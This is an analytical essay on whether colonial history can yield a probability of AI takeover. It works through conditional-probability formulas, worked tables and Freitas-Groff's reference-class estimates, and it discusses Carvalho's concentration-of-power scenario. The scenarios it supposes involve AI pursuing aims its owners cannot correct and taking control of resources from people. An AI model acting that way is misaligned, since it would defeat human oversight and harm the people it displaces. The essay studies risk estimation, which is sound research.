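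In Carvalho's scenario, a few companies come to control a large part of the world's intellectual work, and their owners then stop needing other people. He argues that European elites accepted public education, welfare and wider voting rights partly because they needed healthy, skilled workers and feared strikes and riots. AI and robots could replace the workers, and automated surveillance could suppress the protests. He cites research showing that local governments in China buy more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology helps suppress further unrest. A rich family with enough robots could produce its own food, clothing and buildings, leaving few transactions to tax.

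Full automation would remove the main limit on colonial rule that Ronald Robinson described, the need for local collaborators. The Congo's rubber companies killed villagers but still needed them to collect the rubber. Owners of fully automated industries would not need workers, so refusing to work, the colonised peoples' most effective form of resistance, would achieve nothing.

Carvalho's last mechanism is that people might stop learning difficult skills, because they could not compete with AI and would have fewer successful people to imitate. Human abilities would then decline as machines improved. Economists usually assume instead that people will move into whatever work AI does relatively badly. The cultural losses of colonised peoples are an imperfect precedent for such a decline, because they usually followed the loss of land, of self-government and often of children. It is hard to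 know how much harm an unfamiliar technology would have done on its own.

In a footnote, Carvalho offers the samurai as a milder example. Conscripts with rifles made samurai swordsmanship obsolete, and the samurai lost their position in society within a few years. This case better separates the effects of technology from those of foreign conquest, since Japan stayed independent. It is also more encouraging, because many former samurai found work as officials, teachers and policemen. Their skills in reading, writing and administration were still valuable, but Carvalho fears that AI will leave people no comparable skills to fall back on.

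The game of Go gives a little evidence for both outcomes. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the top human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Other players studied the programs' moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one of them beat a leading program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. But professional Go players can still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play, and few other occupations have that protection.

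## Turning the historical share into a probability for AI

The differences between AI and the colonisers have no set numerical values, so anyone who wants a probability has to choose them. The arithmetic is easy and shows how much of the answer comes from history and how much from beliefs about AI.

### A conditional probability

When Cortés landed in Mexico, the Spaniards were already a separate party with their own aims. The share of weaker societies that lost is therefore an estimate of a *conditional probability*, the chance that people lose given that they face a separate, stronger party pursuing its own ends. That share can't be used to estimate the chance that AI will become such a party, however many conquests it includes.

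Writers who use historical analogies often state this condition without giving it a probability. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares superintelligence to the Normans, who turned a small base into lasting control of larger and older societies, and to the European powers that divided Africa. But the Norman comparison is about an AI with "a comparable edge in planning, coordination, and tools", and the African one is about a "misaligned" AI, whose goals conflict with ours. A reader can accept both comparisons and still think such an AI is unlikely.

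The calculation therefore needs two factors:

P(AI takeover) = P(AI becomes a separate, stronger party) × P(people lose, given such a party)

If AI never becomes such a party, people could still lose control of their lives to the companies that own it, as Carvalho fears. The formula leaves that out, so its result is not the total chance of a bad outcome.

The first factor combines three conditions. AI would have to become more capable than the people and institutions that opposed it, pursue aims that its owners could not correct, and act for itself rather than as a tool of rival governments. Someone might put the chance of greater capability at 80 percent, the chance of uncorrectable aims given that capability at 50 percent, and the chance of independent action given both at 50 percent, for a combined chance of 20 percent. Evidence for such numbers has to come from tests of AI systems, incidents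 like the attack on Hugging Face, and forecasts of what companies will build.

### A worked example

Ertan and colleagues counted 92 countries that became colonies and 19 that did not, which puts the odds of colonisation at about 4.8 to 1. Suppose that the absence of disease halves these odds, to 2.4 to 1. The chance of losing to a stronger party is then 2.4 / 3.4, or about 71 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI becomes a separate, stronger party, the chance of takeover is about 14 percent. If there is a 90 percent chance, it is about 64 percent. The halving, the 20 percent and the 90 percent are all illustrations.

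The table repeats the calculation for other ways of counting the losers.

| Historical share that lost | Share | After halving the odds | × 20% | × 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, western European colonies only | 83% | 71% | 14% | 64% |
| Countries, with other empires and semi-colonial states | 95% | 91% | 18% | 82% |
| People, by population in 1500 | 60% | 43% | 9% | 39% |
| People, by population in 1820 | 45% | 29% | 6% | 26% |
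| People in 1820, with China and others as losers | 90% | 82% | 16% | 74% |

The results in this table depend most on the chance that AI becomes a separate, stronger party. Raising that chance from 20 to 90 percent multiplies every result by 4.5, while switching from the lowest historical share to the highest roughly triples the result. The takeover risk also can't be higher than this chance, so someone who puts the chance at 5 percent will get a risk of at most 5 percent, even if every weaker society in history lost.

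The disease adjustment has the smallest effect, at least when we start from the country count. Removing it raises the estimate from 14 percent to 17 percent. Halving the odds may also overcorrect for disease. If we drop the Americas and Oceania, where epidemics did the most damage, the odds of colonisation fall from 4.8:1 to about 3.3:1, a cut of only about a third.

The size of AI's advantage is another large uncertainty. By 1750 western Europeans had colonised only 6 of the 86 countries outside the Americas, or 7 percent. If AI had only a slight edge, like the one Kokotajlo bases his argument on, 7 percent might be a better historical share than 83 percent. The chance of takeover would then be about 1 percent with the 20 percent input and 6 percent with the 90 percent input. This comparison exaggerates how much a smaller advantage lowers the share, because Europeans had no clear lead over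 many Asian states in 1750. Still, the size of the advantage can change the answer more than any input in the table, so a useful estimate has to specify it.

### Adjusting twice for the same difference

Disease is one of several differences that might justify lowering the odds. A reader who halves the odds for disease might halve them again because humanity has organised states and modern weapons, and a third time because AI would start out under human law. Together, these reduce the odds from 4.8 to 1 to 0.6 to 1, a probability of 38 percent. This is correct only if each halving covers only the effect not already counted in the others.

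Suppose that 50 of 100 past societies suffered epidemics and had no steel weapons, and 48 of them lost. The other 50 had steel and no epidemics, and 35 of them lost. Overall, 83 societies lost and 17 did not, so the odds of losing were 4.9 to 1. Among the 50 with steel and no epidemics, the odds were 35 to 15, or 2.3 to 1, slightly less than half the overall odds. Someone who reduces the overall odds by this factor once for the absence of epidemics and again for steel counts the same difference twice. They get a 53 percent chance of losing for such a society, when the true figure is 70 percent.

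These numbers are invented, but the real cases overlap in the same way. The American countries had the worst epidemics, and their peoples also had no steel or horses. In the regressions of Ertan and colleagues, early development overlaps heavily with geography and disease, so their separate effects can't simply be added.

Double counting can also happen between the two factors in the formula. The fact that people design AI is a good reason to lower the chance that it will pursue ends of its own. If we assume it does pursue them, the same fact is much less reason to lower the chance that people lose. Double counting can also make an estimate too high. Someone who raises the odds because software can copy itself, and again because AI systems would outnumber people, has mostly counted one advantage twice.

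### Losing is not extinction

The 14 and 64 percent in the worked example are chances of something like colonisation, not of everyone dying, since descendants of the earlier inhabitants are still the majority in most of the 92 countries.

Estimating the chance of extinction requires a third factor, the chance that nobody survives a takeover. If the chance of takeover is 14 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.14 percent when this factor is 1 percent and 7 percent when it is 50 percent. Colonial history does little to narrow this range, because the peoples who disappeared mostly had very small populations.

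Colonisation may also be too mild a comparison in one respect. Colonial rule usually ended, but an AI that didn't need human collaborators might never have to give up control.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff took a broader approach, which he had not seen anyone try for superhuman AI. For each of six reference classes, he collected estimates of how often extinction followed, how much the newcomer came to control, or both. The estimates cover the first ten years, the first fifty years and the whole lifetime of the new technology or species.

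He measures takeover as the share of resources otherwise available to people that AI would control instead. This is broader than losing control against our wishes, since people might hand over resources willingly and be better off. The table gives his weighted averages over fifty years.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | Not estimated |
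| Governments and corporations | Not estimated | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% (serious defects only) | Not estimated |

He gave the most weight to species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the rest. When two estimates were two ways of deriving the same number, he sensibly reduced their weight to avoid double counting.

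The rate for the species class depends heavily on which species it includes. Half of the world's species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven have apparently caused no extinctions. Dividing the 50 percent by eight gives a rate of about 6 percent per great ape species, and dividing it by the 450 or so primate species gives 0.1 percent. Freitas-Groff includes all three numbers. Someone who thinks AI will resemble humans much more than gorillas should give more weight to the 50 percent.

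For earlier inventions he had to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. He used a standard statistical starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, under which n threatening inventions without an extinction imply a chance of

1 / (2n + 2)

for the next one. Nine such inventions give 1/20, or 5 percent. The result therefore depends mostly on the starting assumption and on how many inventions once looked dangerous enough to count.

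The method of averaging matters even more. The ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. For extinction, Freitas-Groff reports an ordinary average of 3.75 percent and a geometric mean of 0.03 percent, so the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of more than 100. Neither is clearly right, which is a good reason to treat his range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 as more informative than any single number in it.

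For control of resources, his range is 5 to 60 percent, with averages of 16 and 26 percent. The 16 percent average is probably too low because of a mistake. He gives 30.5 percent as the weighted average for AI's future share of the economy, but all seven of his estimates for that share are above 50 percent, and a correctly weighted average can't be lower than every number in it.

Freitas-Groff was surprised that takeover came out so much more likely than extinction. Most of his classes still put extinction well below 50 percent, and he concludes that the past gives reason for serious concern but doesn't make disaster the expected result. That seems a fair reading of his numbers. However, the species class is missing the same condition as the colonial cases, because mammoths met hunters who already had their own aims. He notes that his estimates may be too high because people may get to design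 AI, but he doesn't adjust them for it.

### What adding colonial contact would involve

In the full study's section on governments and corporations, Freitas-Groff considered using figures on the disappearance of indigenous peoples, such as a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will die out. He decided against it because much of this loss came from absorption and assimilation, which are very different from extinction.

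His reason is sound for the extinction estimates, but it doesn't apply to control of resources. Māori survived as a people but had lost about 92 percent of New Zealand's land by 1920, and his takeover measure should capture that kind of outcome. Colonial contact also has an advantage over some of his other classes because it includes many losses and many escapes. With the Jeffreys prior, 92 losses in 111 cases give an estimate of 83 percent. Even if those cases provide only as much information as nine independent ones, the estimate is about 80 percent, so the prior hardly matters.

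The country data in Putterman's *Data for: Who was colonized and when?* (2016) are public, but they cover only whether and when each country became a colony. A researcher would need to add how much land, revenue and legal authority each society had lost after, say, fifty years. The larger sample of 136 countries in *Land productivity and colonization* would add little because it includes most of the same conquests, so the two datasets together should get the weight of one.

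Applying the historical share to AI would also require converting colonial timescales into AI timescales. For species, Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would change the world at a biological pace, with almost no effect in fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that AI would have as much effect as humans have had once computers had done as much computation as human brains, which he expected within fifty years. Neither assumption suits colonial contact, whose pace varied widely. Tenochtitlan fell two years after Cortés landed, while most of Africa stayed independent for nearly four centuries after Portuguese ships first rounded the Cape.

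If the new class received a fifth of the total weight and entered at 83 percent, Freitas-Groff's lower average for control of resources would rise from 16 to 29 percent. But using 83 percent means assuming that AI is already a separate, stronger party. With the worked example's 14 percent instead, the average would stay at about 16 percent, and with 64 percent it would rise to about 26 percent.

Nobody seems to have published a probability for AI based on colonial contact since Freitas-Groff's study. Even a perfect count of past conquests would not settle whether AI will have goals of its own, which limits how much a newer estimate would help.
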